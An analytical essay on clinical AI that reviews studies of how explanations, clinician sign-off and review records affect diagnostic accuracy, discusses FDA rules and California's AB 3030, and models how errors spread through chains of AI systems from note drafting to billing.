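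Radiologists' diagnoses were most accurate when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning with its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone. The others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with working alone, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with the reasoning. Only the gain with reasoning was statistically significant.

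| Users | Explanation | Points added beyond the output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | Highlighted areas of the X-ray | 1.5 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased models | Highlighted areas of the X-ray | 2.3 |
| Neurosurgeons | Heatmap | 0.8 |
| Dermatologists | Features of the skin lesion | 2.8 |
| Radiologists | List of five possible diagnoses | −2.5 |
| Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 |

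Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures do not support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis with a brief explanation adopted it 25.0% of the time when the explanation was correct and 30.6% when the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists who saw the list of alternatives did worst, adopting a wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.

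Some of the gain probably came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis. One extra right answer could add up to 5 points to the group's average if it led every radiologist to change a wrong diagnosis to the right one. The advantage over the plain diagnosis was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), so the explanation itself may account for little of it.

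The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. A regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the reasoning. They also compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases in which the format could matter most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the reasoning.

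All but one of these explanations raised average accuracy at least slightly compared with the output alone. Radiologists were 2.5 points less accurate with the list of possible diagnoses than with the diagnosis alone, though a difference that small could be due to chance. Neither Jabbour's results nor Spitzer's show that explanations help clinicians reject many more wrong outputs. The gains could instead come from clinicians being more willing to accept correct ones.

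A more direct test is to give clinicians false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers shuffled the features and contributions behind an AI's suggested insulin doses without warning the doctors. If doctors accept a dose as readily with shuffled reasons as with real ones, they aren't using the reasons to check it. The test covered only ten cases, too few for a firm answer, but other researchers could repeat it with more cases.

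### What clinicians ask for

Schopp and colleagues asked 20 clinicians what they wanted to know about AI in neurotechnology. Only three brought up formal explanation methods, such as feature importance, without being prompted. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. More cared about what the system would do to the patient, and seven wanted clear safety limits on its actions. Four wanted to know whether the training data represented patients like theirs, and one suggested links to the publications behind a result.

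The figure of three in 20 probably understates the interest in explanations, because people may value something they don't think to mention. The radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed wanted to know where the software's answers came from, but not how the whole model worked. One said that if the software flags something she has missed, she looks at that spot again. She uses the heatmap mainly to see where to look, and it can help with that even if it reveals little about the model's reasoning.

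Clinicians also judge an output by whether they agree with it. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 people about software that infers mental states and behaviour from phone and wearable sensor data. Of the 20 clinicians, six said an output should fit existing beliefs and experience, and eight said it should fit other sources they trusted. Six wanted clear criteria for how the software classifies patients, but only one asked to see which variables had contributed to an output.

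Agreement with the clinician is a poor test of an output, as Rai and colleagues warn. An output can improve a decision only when it differs from what the clinician would have done without it. If she trusts outputs only when they match her view, she keeps her mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Explanations could make this worse if she reads them as support for what she already thinks.

Users' trust can also rise without any improvement in the system. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) suggests that good explanations may partly make up for trust lost through unreliability. That would help a developer whose users had overreacted to a few errors, but it would harm patients if the users had been right to lose trust.

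### Whether cited sources support the text

The request for links to sources is easier to meet with generated text than with a risk score. Liu and colleagues argue that traceable sources are often more useful than feature attribution for such text. They also suggest that a system should refuse to answer or ask for human input when its sources are insufficient. But a citation in generated text is also an output and can be wrong.

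*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) checked the sources that seven language models gave for their answers to medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. A language model did most of the checking and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Newer models may cite more accurately. The study tested citations of web pages rather than of a patient's own notes, which give a system far fewer documents to choose from.

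If a chart summary contains 30 statements and each source link takes 20 seconds to open and compare, checking them all by hand takes ten minutes, which may be more time than the summary saved. Clinicians will therefore check only a few, and errors in the others can pass unnoticed. Sources are the most useful of these grounds when the next user is a machine, because a program can check every link. A heatmap usually stays in the image viewer, and a program is no better protected than a person against an unfaithful rationale.

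Even a perfect match between a statement and its source has limited value if the source came from AI. In the running example, "history of pulmonary embolism" could link to the radiology report, and both a clinician and a checking program would find it fully supported. They would see the detector's score of 0.62 only if the report also linked to the detector's result.

### The independent-review test in US law

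In the United States, the FDA's regulation of decision-support software depends partly on whether a professional can check the grounds for a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency reads these conditions.

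The table applies the four conditions to the detector and the ordering agent in the running example.

| Condition | Clot detector | Ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Not met | Met, because it reads text |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Not met | Met, if the line in the summary counts as medical information |
| Supports a professional's decision without giving a specific directive | Not met | Doubtful if it proposes a single drug |
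| Lets the professional review the basis | Can't change the result | Depends on what the agent shows her |

Software must meet all four conditions, so the detector remains a device however well its maker explains it. If software fails the third condition because only one option is clinically appropriate, but meets the other three, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and the data they used. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. Much of this information overlaps with the 31 source attributes that ONC is removing from its certification programme, so developers who want to stay outside device regulation still have a reason to provide it.

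The FDA's hypothetical examples show that general documentation isn't enough. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A product trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails because the doctor can't see which information it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A tool that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

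The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It adds that *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, increases when people have to act urgently. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even with an excellent explanation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of the earlier language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition.

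The condition concerns whether software enables review, which is easier to establish than whether review catches errors. In Jabbour's study, clinicians could see that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, but the clinicians' accuracy still fell. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition. Such testing would be much more informative if it included wrong recommendations and measured how many the professionals rejected.

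Failing the test leaves a product subject to device regulation rather than banning it, which makes sense for software that clinicians can't check. The test's weakness is that software that passes avoids the FDA's own review of its accuracy, on the assumption that clinicians will catch its mistakes. The experiments give little support for that assumption.

The exemption also requires software to make its recommendations to a health professional. On that wording, a tool that sends its recommendations straight to another program wouldn't qualify. The ordering agent is different because a physician approves its drafts.

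The guidance treats radiology reports and summary information from legally marketed detection software as medical information rather than as images. A program that uses a detector's output can therefore be exempt even though the detector is a regulated device. The FDA sets limits. It generally counts a device's results as medical information when people use them as the device's labelling allows, and it expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information".

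The ordering agent arguably breaches both limits, because its input lists a flag for suspected cases as a diagnosis, without its source. Its developer may be unable to tell this from the summary. The agent could show the physician the line "history of pulmonary embolism" beside the matching passage in a treatment guideline, and she could review that basis carefully and find nothing wrong.

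## Human review and what a sign-off tells the next user

A *sign-off* is the step by which a clinician approves an output and makes it part of the record. Hospitals and regulators rely on it as the main safeguard for AI-drafted text. When the physician approves the ordering agent's draft, the order shows her name to the pharmacist who fills it and to any program that reads it later, but it doesn't show what she did before signing. She may have compared the summary with the original scan report, or she may have clicked through twenty drafts at the end of a clinic.

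### Four acts behind one signature

A clinician may open the text, read it and check it against the patient's data before signing it, and by signing she takes responsibility for it. These acts offer very different levels of protection. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. A scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination.

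| Act | What the clinician does | Would it catch this error? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Brings the note up on the screen | No |
| Reading | Goes through every line | Only if the diagnosis surprises her |
| Checking | Compares the note with the scan report | Yes |
| Taking responsibility | Signs | No, but it settles who must answer for the note |

A signature shows that a clinician took responsibility for a note, but a later reader can't tell from it whether she checked the note. The reader does know whom to phone with a question, and being responsible gives the clinician a reason to check. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians in California, who gave reducing legal risk as one of their main reasons for changing drafts.

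Official guidance often leaves open how a clinician should review a draft. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits. The "drafting fiction" is the documents' shared idea that AI text remains provisional until a clinician has reviewed it. The 13 documents written specifically about scribes agree strongly that clinicians must check the draft, but they give much less guidance on how to check it, how long that should take or what evidence of the check should remain. According to an Australian information sheet, clinicians should confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete", which they cannot do by reading the note alone.

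### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias test how well clinicians resist an AI error they are shown. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

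| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the two sets of images were equally difficult, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same on both. The gap therefore measures how much the suggestions swayed radiologists, including both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

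Written advice from a language model had a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others.

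These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because half the cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the doctors given flawed advice were right in about 62% of the altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some who got the altered cases right may never have seen the wrong advice.

The trial's abstract attributes the whole fall to automation bias, but the design doesn't support that conclusion. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how many errors came from being misled and how many from missing the correct advice that the other group received.

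Reviewers may do better if cues direct their attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design can't show which cue helped, and a traffic light is useful only if the models behind it detect the error.

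The error rates in these trials were 30% and 50%, far above what a hospital would tolerate. In practice, a reviewer may read dozens of sound drafts before a bad one appears, which makes it hard to stay alert. The protocol of the 44-doctor trial, *Trust or Verify*, also lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives that favour speed as reasons why automation bias could be worse in real clinics. But a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask more questions, which isn't possible with a written case.

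A real-world trial found no sign that doctors had copied AI content. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell the two groups apart. The paper calls this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. That claim is too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong, because the researchers did not plant errors.

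### Errors in notes before and after review

A clinician who reviews a visit note is better placed to catch errors than the doctors in these trials, because she was at the visit. There is good evidence that AI drafts contain errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes. They found that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Omissions were the most common error, occurring in 18% of drafts, though most were mild.

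Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors and to try to refute each one they found. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. For example, some notes of telephone consultations included a physical examination. Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

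The number of errors they counted depended heavily on the standard. Their procedure confirmed 9.3% of a sample of candidate errors with a strict instruction and 79.0% of the same candidates with a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. The 5.3% from Davis and the 31.3% from Fox and colleagues don't conflict, because physicians at Davis judged which errors could cause serious harm, whereas Fox and colleagues also counted less serious ones.

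Both studies measured drafts, but a later reader needs the error rate after sign-off, and there is much less evidence on that. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* comes close to measuring it. An audit of 50 drafts found one with an invented item, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each finalised that draft. Five removed the item, and the least experienced left it in. With only one error and six reviewers, the true rate at which physicians catch such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%.

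*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites a larger effect. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It is unclear how far this applies to AI scribes. As *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains, traditional speech recognition turns the clinician's own dictation into text. She therefore already knows what the note should contain. An AI scribe composes the note from a conversation and has to choose what to leave out. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

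In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those with more trust in the tools checked less, while those who had seen errors checked more. The survey doesn't show whether clinicians were careless or sensibly concentrated on risky passages, and the share of errors they caught may differ from the share of content they verified. Practice also varies widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes said they corrected nearly all of the documents, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

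Clinicians are similarly tempted to skim AI-drafted messages to patients. New York University researchers found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Checking one laboratory result could take that long. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts could add editing work in some cases, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time is therefore partly relying on its clinicians to check little.

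### From draft errors to signed errors

If a share *e* of drafts contains a serious error and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of signed notes that still contain one is

e × (1 − c)

Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, close to the figure from Davis, and reviewers catch 60% of them. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 contain a serious error and reviewers correct 30, so 20 of the signed notes (2%) still have one. The 60% is an assumption, since no study has established the true rate for AI-drafted notes.

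Review has more than halved the errors, and a reader who relies on a single signed note will usually be safe. But if each signed note has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, and the errors are independent, a program that summarises ten notes has about an 18% chance of reading at least one with a serious error (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The average also hides differences between reviewers. Suppose half the notes come from clinicians who check each draft against the chart and catch 90% of serious errors, and half from clinicians who skim and catch 30%.

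| Type of review | Notes | Serious errors in drafts | Left after signing | Error rate in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 500 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Skimmed | 500 | 25 | 17.5 | 3.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2.0% |

A skimmed note is seven times as likely to contain a serious error as a carefully checked one, but both have the same signature. A reader who knew how the clinician had reviewed each note could rely on the carefully checked ones and recheck the rest.

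### Whether review should remove the AI mark

Under California's AB 3030, passed in 2024, clinics, physicians' offices and other health facilities can use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information without disclosing it if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message (California Legislature, 2024). Otherwise, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The Medical Board of California (2024), which can act against physicians who break the law, listed the exemption for reviewed messages among recent amendments to the bill.

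The exemption is reasonable. When a doctor reads a drafted reply, corrects it and sends it under her name, it becomes her advice, just as a letter typed by an assistant would. A disclaimer could make the patient doubt advice the doctor had confirmed. The exemption also encourages review, because a clinic must have someone read its messages before it can send them without the disclaimer.

How well the rule works depends on how many errors review catches. If 5% of drafted messages contain a serious error, 1,000 unreviewed messages include 50 bad ones, all with a disclaimer. If review catches 60% of the errors, 1,000 reviewed messages include 20 bad ones without a disclaimer, and patients are right to trust those messages more. If review catches only 10%, there are 45 bad ones, and patients have lost the warning while gaining almost no protection. The law requires messages to be read and reviewed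 but sets no standard for either. Metnick, a partner at the law firm Sheppard Mullin, advises providers to make sure review doesn't become a rubber stamp, and mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

Under HL7's approach, the AI label stays on after review. The argument for this is that the label records where the text came from, and review doesn't change that. A hospital tracing a faulty model's outputs also needs to find the ones that clinicians signed. Readers can't reliably tell from the wording whether AI wrote a text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small test in which health professionals recognised 73% of GPT-3.5's replies to patients as AI-written, but only 50% of doctors' replies as human.

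The AI label doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the output, so it is better to keep the label and add a separate entry for the review. If reviewers removed the label instead, a later user could no longer learn that AI was involved, and careless reviewers would remove it as easily as careful ones.

The two rules don't conflict in practice, because AB 3030 concerns what a patient sees in a message and the HL7 label is for software that handles health data. A clinic can send a reviewed reply without the disclaimer and still keep the AI label on the copy in the patient's record.

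### What a record of review could add

A Provenance record can name the reviewer but doesn't show what she did. A hospital could record more evidence of the review, although each kind can mislead.

| Record | What a later user could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation, a box the clinician ticks | She states that she reviewed the text | One click looks the same whether or not she read it |
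| Time spent | A very short time rules out full reading | The note may have been open while she did something else |
| Edits | Which passages she changed | A correct draft may need no changes |
| Sources opened | Which evidence she had on her screen | Opening a report doesn't mean comparing it with the text |

Ontario's auditor general found that the province did not require users to confirm that they had checked AI notes, CP24 (2026) reported. She recommended that vendors build in a control that forces users to make this attestation, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. A forced click may remind some clinicians to look, but it adds little to a signature. Atiku describes a proposal from Ontario's privacy commissioner that AI scribes flag unreviewed content and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. This would be more useful to downstream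 software, which would at least not receive a raw draft by accident.

The time a clinician takes before signing a note is most useful for identifying notes signed too quickly to have been read in full. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word note takes two and a half minutes to read, so a clinician who signs it after 15 seconds has not read it all. A long time is much weaker evidence that the clinician did read it. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

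Edits are more informative than a sign-off, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully a physician reviewed a draft. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unchanged. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because they had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, and some of this variation reflects personal style or billing rules rather than the correction of errors.

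The content of an edit can be much more useful. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* examined drafts from 200 visits and found that changes most often concerned clinical facts such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and rarely language style. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that, among edits that replaced wording, more added expressions of uncertainty than removed them. In the running example, if a radiologist had changed the drafted "pulmonary embolism" back to "suspected pulmonary embolism", a later user who could see the edit would know that she had considered the diagnosis and thought it was unproven.

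A record of which sources a clinician opened is the best evidence, though not proof, that she checked the text. If she opened the scan report before signing "no demyelination", that line deserves more trust than one she approved without opening anything. This evidence is weaker for a visit note, because she may have checked the text against her own memory of the conversation without opening a source.

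The most informative record would link a specific statement to the check made on it, such as "pulmonary embolism: compared with second scan". The ordering agent could then act on that entry without guessing what a signature meant. Recording this for every sentence would take far too long, but a hospital could require it only for diagnoses, drugs and allergies. Fox and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in areas including medication and allergy information, so this would cover much of the risk.

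Clinicians may reasonably object to software that records how long they spend reading an AI output, especially if a lawyer could later use the log against them. If managers reward longer reading times or more edits, clinicians can do both without checking the output.

A hospital could measure how well its review process works overall. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and had primary-care doctors edit the drafts. A hospital could regularly run a similar test on its own staff, using invented patients so that no planted error could reach a real chart. Each department's catch rate could then accompany its signed notes. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, 1% of signed notes still do when the catch rate is 80%, and 4% do when it is 20%. At the lower catch rate, a downstream user would have good reason to check the important facts again.

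## What is lost when one system feeds another

After a clinician signs a note, other programs may condense it, turn it into billing codes or use it to propose treatment. Each step can introduce an error or drop the details that would have let a later user notice an earlier one. The loss of detail is harder to see, because each program's output may match its input.

### Four losses in the running example

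The software converted the detector's score of 0.62 into a flag because it exceeded the threshold of 0.50. No later program can recover the score from the flag, and the loss is greatest for a program that combines several results. Suppose a second tool estimates the risk of a clot from blood tests and vital signs, and both tools give one patient a score of 0.45. Neither tool raises a flag, so a program that receives only flags gets two negative results. But if 10% of such patients have a clot, each score of 0.45 multiplies the odds of a clot by about 7.4. Together the scores raise the probability from 10% to 86%, provided that both tools are calibrated and their evidence is independent.

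The drafting model then turned "suspected pulmonary embolism" into "pulmonary embolism". Language models make the same mistake when they read records. *Med-HEAL* (2026) classifies the errors these models make when they answer questions about hospital discharge summaries. In one example, a model was asked for a patient's final diagnosis and answered "pneumonia", which was only the initial working diagnosis.

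People also record suspected diagnoses as confirmed ones, sometimes because the rules require it. Under US coding guidelines, if a hospital inpatient's diagnosis is still "suspected" at discharge, coders generally enter the code as if the patient had the condition. They may not do this for outpatients. A program that reads only the codes therefore can't distinguish inpatients with a confirmed diagnosis from those with a suspected one.

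When the summarising model wrote "history of pulmonary embolism", it presented a program's inference as a fact about the patient. Some systems are designed to treat an earlier step's output as fact. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic pipeline whose first step extracts a timeline, test results, and positive and negative findings from the case text. Later steps treat these fields as "the only source of patient truth". This should help to stop them inventing facts, but it also means they can't correct the extraction. If the first step lists a suspected clot as a positive finding, the later steps have to reason as if the patient had one.

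If three later notes repeat a recorded history, a program may also count them as three sources that agree, even though all three are based on one scan.

The detector's maker tested it on patients whose doctors suspected a clot, but nothing in the flag or the later text shows whether this patient's doctors suspected one. Rewording did not cause this remaining loss.

### What a flag means at 10% and at 2%

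With its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, the detector is 18 times as likely to flag a scan with a clot as one without (0.90 / 0.05). A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a clot by 18:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 18

| Prevalence | Odds before | Odds after | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |

In 1,000 scans at a prevalence of 2%, the detector would correctly flag 18 of the 20 scans with a clot and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 without one. A receiving program needs the prevalence as well as the flag to distinguish the two rows of the table.

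Losing both the score and the population is worse than losing either alone. Suppose the scores are calibrated for a population in which 10% of patients have a clot, and the same appearance on a scan is equally strong evidence in other populations. Where the prevalence is 2%, a score of 0.51 then means a 16% chance of a clot, and a score of 0.99 means 95%. A program that has the prevalence and the flag but not the score can calculate the average chance, 27%, but not whether a particular patient's chance is closer to 16% or 95%.

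The receiving program also has to use the prevalence among the patients who were scanned, which may be very different from the prevalence among the patients it usually handles. In an anticoagulant clinic, half the patients might have had a clot. A program that started from 50% would calculate that a flag was right 95% of the time. But some of those patients are in the clinic because of such a flag, so the program would be counting the same evidence twice.

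### Four steps that are each right 95% of the time

Suppose four systems work in series, and each produces a correct output from a correct input 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the final output is correct about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

| Assumption | Right at the end |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, none caught | 81% |
| All four systems fail on the same cases | 95% |
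| No two systems ever fail on the same case | 80% |
| Each system is right only 90% of the time in the chain, errors independent | 66% |
| Independent errors, and a final reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs | 93% |

If four systems in a chain are each right 95% of the time on these patients and nobody catches errors, the final output must be right between 80% and 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 81%. In medicine, errors probably cluster on the same patients, because a long and contradictory record is hard for every program that reads it, so 81% is probably too pessimistic.

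A system may be less accurate in a chain than in its supplier's tests. A summarising model tested on notes that doctors wrote may do worse on notes that another model drafted, and upstream systems often pass on the harder cases. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% at each step is likely to lower the chain's overall accuracy by more than any overlap in errors raises it.

The calculation also holds only if "right" means right about the patient. But suppliers usually test a product against its own input, and by that standard the summary and the proposed order in the running example were both correct. If the first system's input was already wrong or incomplete, four suppliers could each truthfully report 95% while the chain was right about the patient much less than 81% of the time.

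### Experiments on chains of language models

Two experiments from 2026 measured what happens to claims as they pass through several language models in series. Neither was clinical.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns these into prose, and the fourth reviews the prose for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the text from the one before. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output. After every stage, they looked for these errors by having GPT-4o judge the text without source documents and by using a simple program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

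| Stage | Form of the planted error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single figure | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| 2 | Calculation based on the figure | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| 3 | Prose that explains the result | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In one illustration, a company's costs appear as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% rise, the third attributes the rise to supply problems, and the fourth approves the report because it is consistent.

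Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents rework them. This is plausible, but the table probably overstates the effect because its percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors at every stage, including any that a later agent had left out of its text. In a related experiment by the same researchers, with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still in the final report. Some of the missing errors had therefore been left out of the text rather than hidden in it, although conclusions based on them may have remained.

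GPT-4o and the other models tested were better at catching implausible errors than plausible ones. They caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages, many of which looked absurd, but 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts. In a medical record, likewise, a pulse of 700 stands out, but a false report that a 60-year-old once had a blood clot looks like ordinary history.

The researchers also tested where to put checks. With a check after each handoff, 16.2% of planted errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. They conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether there are any. The comparison can't support this, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them.

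The check at the first handoff found 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together found 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently, they would have found 89%. Adding more checks of the same kind later in a chain may therefore catch few additional errors. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent left out the figure instead of using the correct one.

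*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested whether sending provenance with a claim would protect it. The study used claims that Wikipedia has too little evidence to support or refute, and passed each one through five small language models from different developers in turn. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but received no new evidence to check the claim against. The models received only text in one version of the test, and in the other a structured record containing the claim, its source and history, the evidence, and the fact that the evidence was insufficient.

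With text alone, 31.3% of the final outputs still meant the same as the original claim, and 20.7% contradicted it. With the structured record, 95.7% kept the original meaning. The benefit is large, but provenance may not have caused it, because the record also put the claim in its own field, which makes it easier to copy exactly. A third version with the separate field but no provenance would have shown whether provenance contributed.

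Mistral 7B, the fourth model in the chain, returned the complete record in only 64.6% of outputs, while each of the other models did so in more than 99%. The test compared each output with the record supplied at that stage, so the fifth model's score of 99.9% doesn't mean it restored what was missing. If models could pass on only what they had received, at most 64.6% of claims would have reached the end with a complete record. A safer design would use ordinary software to carry the record past each model, so that no model has to reproduce it.

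There is less evidence from clinical chains. *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark that divides a model's reasoning about medical images into stages, comes closest. It replaces the content of individual stages to find which one prevented a correct answer, and measures how mistakes in reading the image or in medical knowledge carry over into later reasoning. These stages are all inside one model, so the benchmark doesn't cover what happens when one company's product feeds another's.

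Singh and Pawar warn that their rates may not hold for medical summaries, where facts are often harder to check than those in company accounts. A hospital could run a similar test on its own software by planting one false finding in an invented patient's scan report, then passing the report through its drafting, summarising and coding programs. The test would show the handoff at which staff and software stop detecting the error.

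### AI-written notes in billing and insurance

The best-documented chain of clinical AI tools runs from drafting notes to billing for care. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, describes coding tools that read the finished note and suggest diagnosis and service codes for the insurance claim. People usually review those codes, but some newer tools may assign them without human review. One developer claims more than 95% accuracy for its coding software, but a code that matches the note can still be wrong about the patient if the note is wrong.

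The codes may then feed a risk model. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run Medicare plans and receive more money for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite one health system that documented 14% more of these diagnoses per visit after it adopted a scribe, and a cancer practice where the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. They point out that such increases often reflect real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out. If nine in ten of the added diagnoses at the cancer practice were real, its records would be more complete but would also gain one false diagnosis for about every nine visits.

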